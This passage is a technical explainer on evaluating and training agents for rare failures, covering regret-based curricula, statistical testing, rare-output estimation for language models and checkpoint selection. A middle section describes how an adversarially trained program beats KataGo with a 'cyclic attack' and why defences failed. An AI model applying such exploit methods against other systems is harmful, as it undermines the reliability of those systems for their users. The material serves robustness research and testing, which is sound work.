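*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a T-shaped maze. The goal is at the left or right end, and the agent cannot see which. It gets 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one, so it can only guess, and averages 0. A policy that knew where the goal was would get 1, so the agent's regret, the difference between the two, stays at 1 however long it trains. In ordinary mazes the highest reward is 0.9, so regret is at most 0.9. The adversary picks the mazes with the highest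 regret, so it keeps choosing T-shaped ones and the agent hardly ever practises the ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

Their lever game is a more extreme case. The agent pulls one of 64 levers and gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and −1 if it isn't. The correct lever is visible in some levels and hidden in others, where the rewards are ten times larger. Guessing in a hidden level gives an average return of about −9.7 when the best possible is 10, so the regret is about 19.7, while the regret in a visible level can never exceed 2. PLR with true regret therefore trained almost entirely on hidden levels, and the resulting policy did little better than chance even when the correct lever was visible.

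This policy minimises the worst-case regret, so a team that tracked only the worst case would see nothing wrong. Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, first trains against the usual adversary. It then excludes the levels used in that training, along with any that look the same to the agent, and minimises the worst-case regret over the rest without changing the agent's behaviour in the situations already covered. In the lever game, ReMiDi's policy always pulled the correct lever when it was visible.

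ReMiDi requires information about which levels the agent can't tell apart, and this information is rarely available outside small simulations. The researchers also designed their experiments to cause stagnation, which they note has not been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks. They attribute this partly to inaccuracy in existing estimates of regret, so better estimates could make stagnation more common.

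### Regret estimates in 2026

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still describes misestimating regret as a fundamental challenge. It warns that errors can direct training toward levels where the agent does badly only because of randomness, or away from levels it could learn from.

One solution is to train a separate policy to convergence in each level and treat its return as the best possible. But *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this takes so much compute that, on a realistic compute budget, getting more accurate estimates means scoring fewer levels. That works poorly for rare scenarios, because the search has to cover many levels to find one.

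Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, looked for an estimate of regret that takes little compute and is sensitive to hard levels. They added a key and a locked door to Minigrid. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, but in a small share the door blocks the only route and the agent has to fetch the key first. Like the delivery robot's blocked doorways, these mazes are rare and require a different plan.

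Their estimate, maximised negative advantage (MNA), measures how far the agent fell short of the best return it predicted for itself. Suppose the delivery robot's value function predicts a return of 0.9, but after a wrong turn it predicts 0.2. A better policy could have collected about 0.9 from the point before the turn, so the regret is at least roughly 0.7. This is a true lower bound if the value function is accurate and the level contains no randomness. MNA averages such shortfalls over the run.

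On test mazes that required the key, PLR was the best of the existing methods with MNA but did extremely poorly with MaxMC or PVL. SFL also did poorly. Mead and colleagues suggest that a success rate alone gives too little information when a level needs several steps in the right order.

In larger mazes, random generation rarely produced a level that needed the key, so there were few such levels to select, whichever estimate was used. Mead and colleagues trained a second network to build each maze piece by piece as the agent explored it, with MNA as the network's reward. This method did substantially better than PLR and ACCEL in the larger mazes, but training took about four times as long.

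MNA does not fully solve the problem of scenarios that the agent always fails. An inaccurate value function can make an impossible level look promising, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. A level with a blocked doorway that the robot has never passed would therefore score zero even if it is solvable, as it does under learnability.

*PACE* (2026) scores a level by how much the policy's parameters change when the agent trains on it, rather than by estimating regret. The change is meant to indicate that the agent is learning. But if the agent never earns a reward in a level, its parameters may change very little, so this score could have a similar weakness.

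### Go programs that lose to one kind of position

In Go programs, an excellent average can hide a specific failure. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human professional in ordinary play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute and won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

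The attacking program is weak enough that amateurs can beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones around a smaller enemy group. KataGo does not detect the danger to the ring until it's too late, and loses all of it at once. The researchers call this a cyclic attack. Human experts can learn to do it without a computer's help, and it also works against several other strong programs.

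KataGo examines possible continuations before each move, but extending this search did not solve the problem. Even with 10 million search steps per move, it lost 72% of its games to the attack. Wang and colleagues had also blocked an earlier attack, which made KataGo end the game too soon. They found the cyclic attack by training a new attacker against the corrected version.

Cyclic positions rarely arise when KataGo plays itself, so they have little effect on its average results. But an opponent who knows about them can aim for one in every game, so a scenario that was rare in training can become common in deployment, as moved cheese does in the mouse example.

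*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of the training games from cyclic positions (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a per cent). For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest attacker, then training a new attacker against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's design was at fault. The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each defence.

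| Defence | Attack | Defender's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from cyclic positions (December 2023 version) | New, non-cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| Training from cyclic positions (May 2024 version) | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
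| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence trained on attacks worked well against those attacks. The new cyclic attacks differed from them mainly in the size and shape of the ring and of the group inside it, which a human player would handle easily. The defended programs had apparently learned to recognise particular rings but not the general danger. The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096.

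In each of the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues stopped training the defender once its win rate levelled off. By then it usually beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games at moderate search settings, yet a new attacker could still exploit it. The plateau showed only that the defender had learned to handle the latest attacker. The experiment doesn't show whether longer training would have helped.

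Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the underlying cause, because playing only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore such positions. They think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might work, but in the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defender.

More recent evidence comes from human players. In July 2026, 台灣大紀元's *圍棋第一人 申真諝2：1擊退AI* (2026) reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's leading player, had beaten KataGo 2–1 in a match. The score does not show whether the cyclic weakness played a part. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported that Ke Jie, a former world champion, said on a livestream in August that people can now beat the strongest programs by deliberately playing strange, seemingly foolish moves. He said this can work even when the program starts with a nine-stone advantage.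 His account is not a controlled test, but it closely matches the attack that Wang and colleagues discovered four years earlier.

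## Measuring failure in rare scenarios

A team that suspects its agent of failing in rare scenarios can run the agent from ordinary starting conditions until it fails, or set up the rare scenarios on purpose. Ordinary runs don't require anyone to guess what might go wrong, but the number of runs needed grows quickly as the failure becomes rarer.

### How many rollouts it takes to see a failure

Suppose the delivery robot always fails at a blocked doorway, never fails anywhere else, and meets a blocked doorway on 0.1% of trips. The chance that 100 random trips all succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so the team would most likely see a perfect score. The team would need about 3,000 trips for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours of driving to test one checkpoint.

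The same calculation gives the most that a clean test can prove. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the team can rule out any p that would make a clean test less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is accurate when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If n runs produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below about 3/n. A hundred trips without a failure show only that the robot probably fails on fewer than about 3% of trips.

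Estimating a failure rate takes many more runs than seeing one failure. If the failure rate is a small number p, the relative standard error of the estimate after n runs is about 1/√(np), so reducing it to 10% takes about 100/p runs.

| True failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one failure | Runs to estimate the rate with a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
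| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 10 million |

Comparing checkpoints also takes many trips. If one checkpoint fails on 0.1% of trips and another on 0.2%, the team needs about 23,500 trips with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### Confidence intervals for any agent

*PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python tool that does much of this arithmetic for any agent whose environment follows Gymnasium, the most common interface for reinforcement learning tasks. The user chooses what to measure, such as the return, the success rate or the chance of hitting an obstacle. The tool then runs the agent until the confidence interval is as narrow as the user asked for, or until it reaches a limit on time or the number of runs.

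The tool's default settings can give misleading results for rare failures. It normally estimates a probability with a textbook confidence interval whose width is proportional to the standard deviation of the results. If no run fails, the standard deviation and the width are both zero. In one demonstration, an agent in a grid maze completed 1,000 runs without a collision, and the tool reported a collision probability of 0.0 with an interval from 0.0 to 0.0. By the rule of three, that result is still consistent with a collision rate of up to about 0.3%.

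Gros and colleagues also include methods they call sound, which reach at least the stated confidence whatever the true rate is. For probabilities, the tool uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which needed about twice as many runs in their experiments. They recommend sound methods for safety-critical uses, but the user has to switch them on.

Using several metrics can reveal how an agent fails. The maze agent reached its goal in 49% of runs and never hit anything, but its runs were long. Gros and colleagues concluded that it often stood still until time ran out, which the average return alone would not have shown.

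### Testing within one scenario

The team can block doorways with boxes itself. If the robot then completes 59 rollouts without a failure, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the robot fails at fewer than 5% of blocked doorways. A robot that failed at 5% of them would pass all 59 with probability 0.95⁵⁹, which is just under 0.05. It would take about 59,000 random trips to encounter 59 blocked doorways.

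Staging the scenario also makes checkpoints much easier to compare. If one checkpoint fails on 0.2% of trips and another on 0.1%, and the whole difference comes from blocked doorways, then the worse one fails at every blocked doorway and the better one at none. A handful of staged rollouts would distinguish them, while random sampling would take 23,500 trips per checkpoint.

A scenario suite extends this to a fixed list of scenarios, with a separate result for each. Testing many scenarios raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. Suppose the robot fails 5% of the time in each of 50 scenarios. Each scenario has about a 4.8% chance of producing 59 rollouts without a failure, so the chance that at least one does is about 92%.

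To be 95% confident in all 50 results together, the team can divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them, which leaves 0.1% for each. Getting 0.95ⁿ below 0.001 takes 135 clean rollouts per scenario, or 6,750 in total. This is only 2.3 times the total of 2,950 needed to test the scenarios separately at 95% confidence each.

These figures assume that no rollout fails. For a single scenario, 93 rollouts with at most one failure also support a failure rate below 5%, but only if the team chose to run 93 in advance. If the team plans 59 rollouts and extends the test to 93 only after seeing a failure, the chance of wrongly passing a robot with a 5% failure rate rises to about 7.5%.

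They also assume that the rollouts are independent samples of the scenario. If the policy always responds the same way and the team never moves the boxes, 59 rollouts are one test repeated 59 times. The team should therefore vary the boxes, the lighting and the robot's approach between rollouts. Kelly and colleagues' results with language models suggest this matters in practice, since most of the question families that strong models failed contained just one troublesome variant.

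Starting each rollout a few metres from the doorway would save time, but the robot might then approach at a speed or angle that would never occur on a complete trip. The team should therefore run some complete trips too.

### Choosing the scenarios

Scenarios can come from incident records, which describe situations that have already caused trouble. In driving, *SAVME* (Schlichting, Boord and colleagues, 2023) took ten scenario types from a classification of crash reports involving autonomous vehicles. It used only crashes in which the autonomous vehicle played an active part, and left out cases such as being hit from behind.

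Experts can add situations that haven't caused an accident yet, as in interPlan's 80 hand-made driving scenarios. Such a list can only include what the experts think of. Anyone who has worked in the delivery robot's building would probably mention boxes in a doorway but might not mention a mirror carried down the corridor.

Each type of scenario then needs specific settings. The team could run a parameter sweep, testing every combination of box height, box colour, lighting and robot speed, but a sweep soon becomes too large. With five values each, three settings give 125 combinations and ten settings give nearly ten million.

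Automated search spends more of the simulation runs on settings that are likely to cause failures. Schlichting and colleagues divided the range of each setting into intervals and counted how often a simulated car had failed in each one. Their program used these counts to choose the next settings, favouring intervals with many failures but still trying those it had rarely tested. It also learned which features of the simulator, such as shadows or camera noise, it could simplify without changing whether the car failed.

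Together, these savings cut the average time to find a failure by up to a factor of 18 compared with choosing settings at random in the full simulator. The method learns about each setting separately, so it is probably less efficient at finding failures that require a particular combination of settings, such as low boxes in dim light.

### From scenario results to a failure rate in use

A scenario suite deliberately includes rare situations far more often than the agent will meet them in deployment, so its average failure rate doesn't estimate the failure rate in deployment. To estimate that rate, the team weights each scenario's failure rate by its share of deployment trips, just as the validation loss weights each scenario by its share of the data.

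The table applies this to the delivery robot in two buildings. In the second, boxes block one trip in twenty.

| Scenario | Failure rate in the suite | Share of trips, first building | Share of trips, second building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear corridor | 0.1% | 95% | 90.3% |
| Person ahead | 1% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| Blocked doorway | 40% | 0.1% | 5% |
| **Failure rate in use** | | **0.18%** | **2.1%** |

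The unweighted average of the three failure rates is 13.7%, which is far too high an estimate for either building. The same tests can be used for both buildings, because moving the robot changes how often each scenario occurs but not how well the robot handles it, provided that blocked doorways are similar in both.

Researchers often have to estimate or assume each scenario type's share. In *SCARCE*, for example, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculated how often a language model would break its safety policy for an assumed share of hostile users. Schlichting and colleagues treated all their scenario types as equally likely, which is reasonable when looking for failures but doesn't give a failure rate on the road.

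Weighting also brings back the averaging gap. In the first building, the overall failure rate would rise only from 0.18% to 0.24% if the robot began to fail at every blocked doorway. The team needs the weighted rate to estimate how many deliveries will fail, and the separate results to see in which scenarios they will fail.

### Using earlier checkpoints to find failures

Somebody has to name the scenarios in a test suite in advance. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) introduces a method that instead learns which starting conditions are dangerous. A good agent fails too rarely to provide examples to learn from, so the method uses records from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often.

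Their method has five steps:

1. During training, record each episode's starting conditions, how far training had progressed, and whether the episode ended in failure. Discard the earliest episodes, in which the agent failed very often.
2. Train a second network, the failure predictor, to estimate the probability of failure f from the starting conditions and the stage of training.
3. To find a failure, draw many random starting conditions, run the agent only from the one with the highest f, and repeat with a new draw until it fails.
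4. To estimate the failure rate, draw random starting conditions and keep each one with probability √f. Run the agent only from those it keeps.
5. Correct for this selection by dividing each failure by √f. Then multiply the average by the mean value of √f over ordinary random starting conditions.

The last two steps are a form of importance sampling. Only the starting conditions come from a different distribution, and the agent acts normally throughout, so each rollout needs a single weight instead of the product over all its steps used in off-policy evaluation. The method uses √f instead of f because the same starting conditions can lead to either success or failure. If the predictor is accurate, the square root gives the least noisy estimate.

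For example, suppose the predictor gives the delivery robot a 25% chance of failing at a blocked doorway and a 0.01% chance on any other trip. The square roots of these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, so the method keeps half of the trips with blocked doorways and one in a hundred of the others. Trips with blocked doorways then make up about 4.8% of the test instead of 0.1%.

If the robot really fails at 40% of blocked doorways and nowhere else, a test of 1,000 trips will include about 48 blocked doorways and 19 failures. Each failure has a weight of about 0.021, which gives an estimated failure rate of 19 × 0.021 / 1,000, or 0.04%. This matches the true rate, although the predictor was wrong about the doorway. In 1,000 ordinary trips, the team would expect 0.4 failures and most likely see none.

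Uesato and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car, which failed if it hit the wall of a randomly generated track, and on a simulated humanoid, which had to stand without falling from a random starting pose. They trained five agents for each task. The table shows how many episodes each approach needed. The rows on finding a failure give the median over the five agents.

| Task | Car | Humanoid |
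|---|---|---|
| Finding one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Finding one failure, failure predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimating the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimating the failure rate, failure predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The researchers required the estimate of the failure rate to be within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time. Using the predictor to search for a failure of the humanoid typically reduced the number of episodes by a factor of 3,100. Including the 70 minutes spent training the predictor, the search was 61 times faster than random testing, which took about three days.

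The humanoid trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes. By the rule of three, random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A team could therefore run as many test episodes as training episodes and still conclude that the agent never falls.

Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This method needs no predictor and found a failure of the humanoid in a median of 10,000 episodes. It found no failures for one of the five agents, however, because that agent had learned to handle all of those starting poses while still failing from others.

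They then used the method to choose among 50 checkpoints from the humanoid's training. With random testing, 36 of the 50 had not failed by the end of the evaluation, so the team would have had to choose one of those at random. With the failure predictor, they quickly identified the weaker checkpoints and chose a policy more than three times as reliable.

Choosing the final checkpoint would not have solved the problem, because it was not among the robust ones. To check the true failure rates, the researchers ran 160,000 episodes with each of the 50 checkpoints, which took 231 days of processor time. Average return usually rises as training continues, but reliability did not rise steadily. The researchers suggest this is because failures were too rare during training for the agent to learn much from them.

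The method assumes that the final agent's failures are related to those of its earlier versions. This held well enough in both tasks, but it may not hold elsewhere. If the delivery robot learned late in training to take doorways at full speed, no earlier checkpoint would have the resulting failures. The predictor would then rate doorways as safe, and the test would contain very few of them.

The estimate would still be correct on average over very many tests, but any single test would probably miss those failures and give too low a failure rate. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside the method as a safeguard. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but random testing would find the new failures only if they were fairly common.

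### Rare outputs of language models

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt correctly 99,999 times and fail once. Several methods published in 2026 estimate such low failure rates without generating hundreds of thousands of answers. Like the failure predictor, they make failures more common and then correct the estimate to account for this.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studies models fine-tuned to avoid a particular failure. In the main example, a model has to write code that compares two passwords without leaking information through its running time. The model fails if it uses an ordinary equality test. Two thousand answers from the fine-tuned model typically contain no failures, but the researchers point out that this doesn't mean its failure rate is zero.

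Their method, ALE, reverses the effect of the fine-tuning and then extends the reversal beyond the original model. If p_M is the original model's probability for the next token and p_N is the fine-tuned model's, the adjusted probability p_α satisfies

log p_α = log p_M + α(log p_M − log p_N) + constant

Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the original. Larger values make the suppressed failure steadily more common. The method has three steps:

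1. Generate unlabelled answers at many values of α, and measure how far their probabilities have moved from the original model's. Use this to choose a value at which failures should be common but not yet nearly universal.
2. Generate about 1,000 answers at that value and label each one as a success or a failure.
3. Use the token probabilities of the failed answers to calculate how fast the failure rate changes with α. Extend this trend in a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, back to α = −1.

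At α = 4.5 in the password example, 124 of 1,024 answers failed, or about 12%. If the trend implied that failures become five times rarer with each unit of α, the fine-tuned model's rate would be 12% divided by 5^5.5, or about 0.0017%. If the true factor were four, the rate would be more than three times higher. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the slope, and also on the line staying straight.

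In 37 of 41 tests, ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. The tests covered failure rates down to a few in 100,000. Its worst estimate was about an eighth of the true rate.

Importance sampling can also produce an estimate from the same answers. It doesn't need a straight line, but it can count only the kinds of failure that appear in the sample. For one coding task, direct counting found 21 failures, and none of those failing programs appeared among the adjusted model's failures. The importance sampling estimate was about 77 times too low, while ALE's was 31% too high.

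ALE needs the token probabilities of both models, and the fine-tuning must have made the failure less common. For the longer coding tasks, Reichherzer and colleagues used an earlier and a later checkpoint of the same fine-tuning run as the two models, so a team that saves its checkpoints may already have the models it needs. But they tested only one model family, with fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

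*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the probability of rarer events. The method trains a modified copy of the model to produce the event often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It then generates text with the copy and uses importance sampling to correct the estimate.

They tested it on 319 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, such as a particular word appearing in a short story. For events with a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, in texts of 50 tokens, the trained copy needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true value 95% of the time, while ordinary sampling would have needed about 92 million. Including the compute used to train the copy, the method used over 800 times less compute than ordinary sampling.

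Training a copy is worthwhile only for very rare events. For one word sequence with a probability of about 0.01%, the method took more than twice as much compute as ordinary sampling.

Yang and colleagues chose events defined by particular words because they could calculate the true probabilities of those events, so the results don't show how well the method would handle a failure such as an agent deleting the wrong files. Their models were also small, the largest having about 2.6 billion parameters. The importance-sampling weights are also a concern for agents, because each weight is a product over every token in the text. The longest texts in the study had 50 tokens, while an agent may write many thousands in one task.

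Another approach breaks one very unlikely event into a chain of more likely ones. An event with a probability of one in a million can be reached through six stages, each with a probability of one in ten given the stage before. Parulekar and Liu (2026) used this approach in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* to estimate the chance that a random input makes a particular word a language model's top choice. At each stage, their method keeps the internal activations closest to producing the word, makes slightly altered copies, and raises the threshold for the next stage.

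They tested it on models with one to four layers, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance-sampling methods that searched for suitable inputs often estimated zero probability for the rarest words. The staged method avoided most of these failures, but some of its estimates were much too low because it depends on an approximate description of how the activations are normally distributed.

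An older method that tends to overestimate the failure rate did worse when Parulekar and Liu treated errors in both directions as about equally serious, but better when they penalised underestimates more heavily. A team deciding whether an agent is safe to release may therefore prefer a less accurate method that rarely underestimates the rate.

### Scenarios nobody can generate

All of these methods need a way to produce the dangerous situation. The failure predictor selects from random starting conditions, so it can't select a blocked doorway if the simulator never creates one. Rutherford and colleagues used CVaR to measure how an agent performs on its worst levels, and their tests have the same limit. ALE and the method from Yang and colleagues both estimate how often a model fails on prompts that somebody has already chosen.

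Extrapolating from near-failures doesn't avoid the problem either. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines a forecasting method that gives every test input a risk score, such as the probability of a harmful answer. The method plots the highest scores against their rarity and extends the line to inputs too rare to appear in the test. This can work even if no test input causes a failure, but it depends on the worst inputs in deployment being more extreme versions of the worst test inputs.

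This assumption fails when a rare kind of input is missing from the test. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a type of prompt that makes up one in 100 million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of this type, while a deployment with ten billion would contain about a hundred. They prove that the forecast can be far too low in such cases. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest probability of a reply starting with an offensive word for all eleven language models they tested.

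Their remedy is to fine-tune the model itself until the forecast becomes accurate. In a grid world where a reinforcement learning agent had to avoid rare traps, this fine-tuning reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 and improved the agent's return. Training the agent directly for higher return reduced the error by a similar factor. With either method, the agent can learn only from traps that appear in its training levels.

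Ordinary trips in the real building offer some protection against scenarios that nobody has imagined. If the robot completes 3,000 of them without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on its total failure rate, with 95% confidence, whatever the causes. This bound holds only while conditions in the building stay the same, and the robot could still fail every time in a scenario that occurs on one trip in 2,000.

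## Stopping training and choosing checkpoints by reward

The tests in the previous section measure how often one checkpoint fails. A team also has to decide when to stop training and which checkpoint to test this thoroughly. Using reward for these decisions avoids the mismatch between validation loss and return, but average reward can still hide rare failures.

### Thresholds, plateaus and picking afterwards

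A team can stop training once performance is good enough, stop once it no longer improves, or train for a fixed budget and pick the best checkpoint afterwards.

Scilab-RL, a framework for running reinforcement learning experiments, ends an experiment by default when the success rate in evaluation averages at least 0.9 over the last three epochs. The user can choose another measure, such as a mean reward above −40. Stopping early is meant to save compute once a policy is good enough. But a delivery robot that fails at every blocked doorway and still succeeds on 99.9% of trips would pass the default threshold, and even one of 0.99.

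TorchRL, a reinforcement learning library built on PyTorch, has a hook that stops training when a metric, by default evaluation reward, plateaus. The hook ignores the first million frames (a frame is roughly one environment step) and then ends training after 100,000 frames without an improvement. As in Keras, any increase counts as an improvement unless the user sets a minimum.

Even with that default, noise in the evaluation can end training before the agent learns to handle rare scenarios. Suppose the robot's team monitors the success rate over 100 ordinary trips. A robot that fails only at blocked doorways has a 90% chance of a perfect score, which no later evaluation can beat. The hook would then end training even if the robot were just beginning to learn to turn round.

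Mills, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Composition of Quantum Circuit Optimisation Passes*, trained an agent to choose a sequence of simplification steps for a quantum circuit. Its return is essentially the fraction of two-qubit gates it removes. Training stopped when the average return on held-out circuits had not improved for more than five measurements, or after 300,000 environment steps. All nine runs levelled off before the step limit, typically stopping at around 150,000 steps.

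The average was a fairly safe signal in this study because the circuits came from eight classes, in roughly equal numbers at least in the test set. With equal shares, an agent that removed no gates from one class would lose up to an eighth of the maximum return, which is much easier to see than the tenth of a percentage point that the delivery robot lost to blocked doorways on ordinary trips.

In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a control program for a simulated robot and repeatedly revise it based on how it ran. After the last revision, they selected the version with the best validation score and reported its success on separate test cases. Choosing a version afterwards protects a team from stopping during a temporary dip, but it requires training to the end of the budget and doesn't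 protect against a poor choice of score.

### A worked choice between two checkpoints

Suppose rare scenarios make up 1% of the cases an agent meets, and a team has to choose between two checkpoints.

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in common cases | 100% | 98.5% |
| Success in rare cases | 0% | 90% |
| Average success | 99.0% | 98.4% |
| Common failures per 10,000 cases | 0 | 148.5 |
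| Rare failures per 10,000 cases | 100 | 10 |

A has the higher average reward. Choosing B instead prevents 90 rare failures but causes 148.5 common ones, so B is better if a rare failure is more than 1.65 times (148.5 / 90) as bad as a common one. If a common failure is a parcel delivered late and a rare one is a robot stuck in a fire exit, the rare failure is surely far more than 1.65 times as bad.

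B can also be better when all failures are equally serious. If rare cases make up a share p of deployment, B has fewer total failures when 0.9p exceeds 0.015(1 − p), which is true when p is above about 1.6%. A team that underestimates the frequency of rare cases by less than half would therefore pick the wrong checkpoint even by its own standard.

If the team knows how bad each kind of failure is, it can weight failures by severity in the score and keep selecting checkpoints by their average score. Often it can't estimate the severity of a rare failure with any confidence, but it can say what success rate would be unacceptable.

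### A stopping rule built on a scenario suite

The rule proposed below combines a minimum for each scenario with the average. Its parts are familiar, but the combination is not an established method.

1. Before training, fix the scenarios, a floor for the success rate in each one, the largest acceptable loss of average success, and a cap on compute that covers both training and testing.
2. During training, save checkpoints at regular intervals. Test each with a few rollouts per scenario and a sample of ordinary trips.
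3. Continue while any scenario is below its floor or average success is still rising. Stop when every floor has held for several checks in a row and the average has levelled off, or when the run reaches the cap.
4. Discard every checkpoint that misses a floor, and every checkpoint whose average success is further below the best in the run than the limit allows. Choose the highest average among the rest.
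5. Run the chosen checkpoint again in every scenario, with fresh starting conditions. Accept it only if these new rollouts support the floors on their own.
6. If no checkpoint passes within the cap, release none of them. The team can then collect more data on the failing scenario, or keep the agent away from places where it occurs.

If the rule requires at least 80% success on rare cases and allows a loss of at most one percentage point in average success, it rejects A and keeps B, which is 0.6 points below A's average. To confirm B, the team could run 100 new rollouts of the rare scenario and allow at most 13 failures. A checkpoint with a success rate of exactly 80% would pass less than 5% of the time, while B would pass about 88% of the time.

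If the limit on average success were half a point, neither checkpoint would qualify. The team would then have to decide openly whether a better record in rare cases is worth an extra 0.6% of failures overall. If the team had selected on average reward, it would have made that decision without noticing.

### Feeding weak regions back into training

A team that tests scenarios during training can also use the results to change what the agent practises. Gros, Groß and colleagues (2023) do this in *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, which extends a method from 2021. Deep statistical model checking (DSMC) runs a trained policy repeatedly from a given starting state until the estimate of its return or success rate is accurate enough.

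The method first divides the possible starting states into regions and picks one representative state from each. In the main experiments, the agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the software then scored every region after each further 10,000. If E_i is the score of region i, from 0 to 1, and β_i is the region's original share of episodes, then its new share is proportional to

(1 − E_i + ε) × β_i

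The small constant ε gives the agent some practice in regions it has mastered, so that it doesn't forget them. A variant replays stored experience from regions where the agent performs poorly more often, instead of changing the starting states.

The researchers tested this on Racetrack, where a simulated car on a slippery grid has to reach a goal line without hitting a wall. The hardest regions are dead ends, where the car must first drive away from the goal, as the delivery robot must at a blocked doorway. Compared with standard deep Q-learning, evaluation stages reduced the variance of return across starting positions by up to about 40% and slightly raised average return.

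The results with a newer version of deep Q-learning are a good example of the averaging gap. On the hardest map, average return was about the same with and without evaluation stages, but return in the dead ends was clearly higher with them. The gains were smaller with an actor-critic algorithm (a type of policy-gradient method), which never learned to reach the goal from most of the map.

Every starting position in Racetrack is equally likely, so results there do not show the formula's weakness when a scenario is rare. Suppose the delivery robot fails at every blocked doorway and succeeds everywhere else. With ε at the researchers' setting of 0.2, the share of episodes with a blocked doorway would rise from 0.1% to only about 0.6%, because the formula multiplies by the original share. If the team first made the two scenarios equally common, blocked doorways would take up 86% of the later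 episodes. The team therefore has to correct the scenario distribution before the method can do much.

The method also requires starting states that cover most of what the agent might encounter. In Müller's 2022 Saarland University thesis, *DSMC Evaluation Stages with Restart*, evaluation stages raised the average chance of reaching the goal from 62% to 72% when the car could start anywhere on the hardest map. On another map, the car could start only at the starting line, and training concentrated on one end of the map. The agent drove badly everywhere else and reached the goal from the starting line only 80% of the time.

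A later version, described in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025), restarts episodes from states the agent has already visited. It replaces the raw score with an estimate of regret, so that the agent doesn't keep practising where slippery ground makes crashes unavoidable. On one map, the new agent reached the goal with probability 0.74, compared with 0.65 for Go-Explore, an earlier method that also restarts from visited states, and 0.50 for standard deep Q-learning. These results come from small grid worlds, and the reported averages leave out training runs that never found the goal. Scherer (2025) notes that the method had been shown to work only in discrete settings.

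### Noisy scores and temporary dips

The more floors a rule has, the more likely it is to reject a good checkpoint by chance. Suppose a checkpoint succeeds 90% of the time in each of 50 scenarios, and the team tests each scenario with ten rollouts. The checkpoint has about a 7% chance of scoring below 80% in any one scenario, so it has less than a 3% chance of clearing an 80% floor in all 50.

The team can avoid this by using a lenient threshold for the first screen and a stricter one for confirmation. If it discards only checkpoints that succeed in fewer than five of ten rollouts in any scenario, the same checkpoint passes all 50 scenarios more than 99% of the time. Checkpoint A would still fail immediately in the rare scenario. Some mediocre checkpoints will pass the first screen, but the fresh rollouts in step 5 are meant to catch them.

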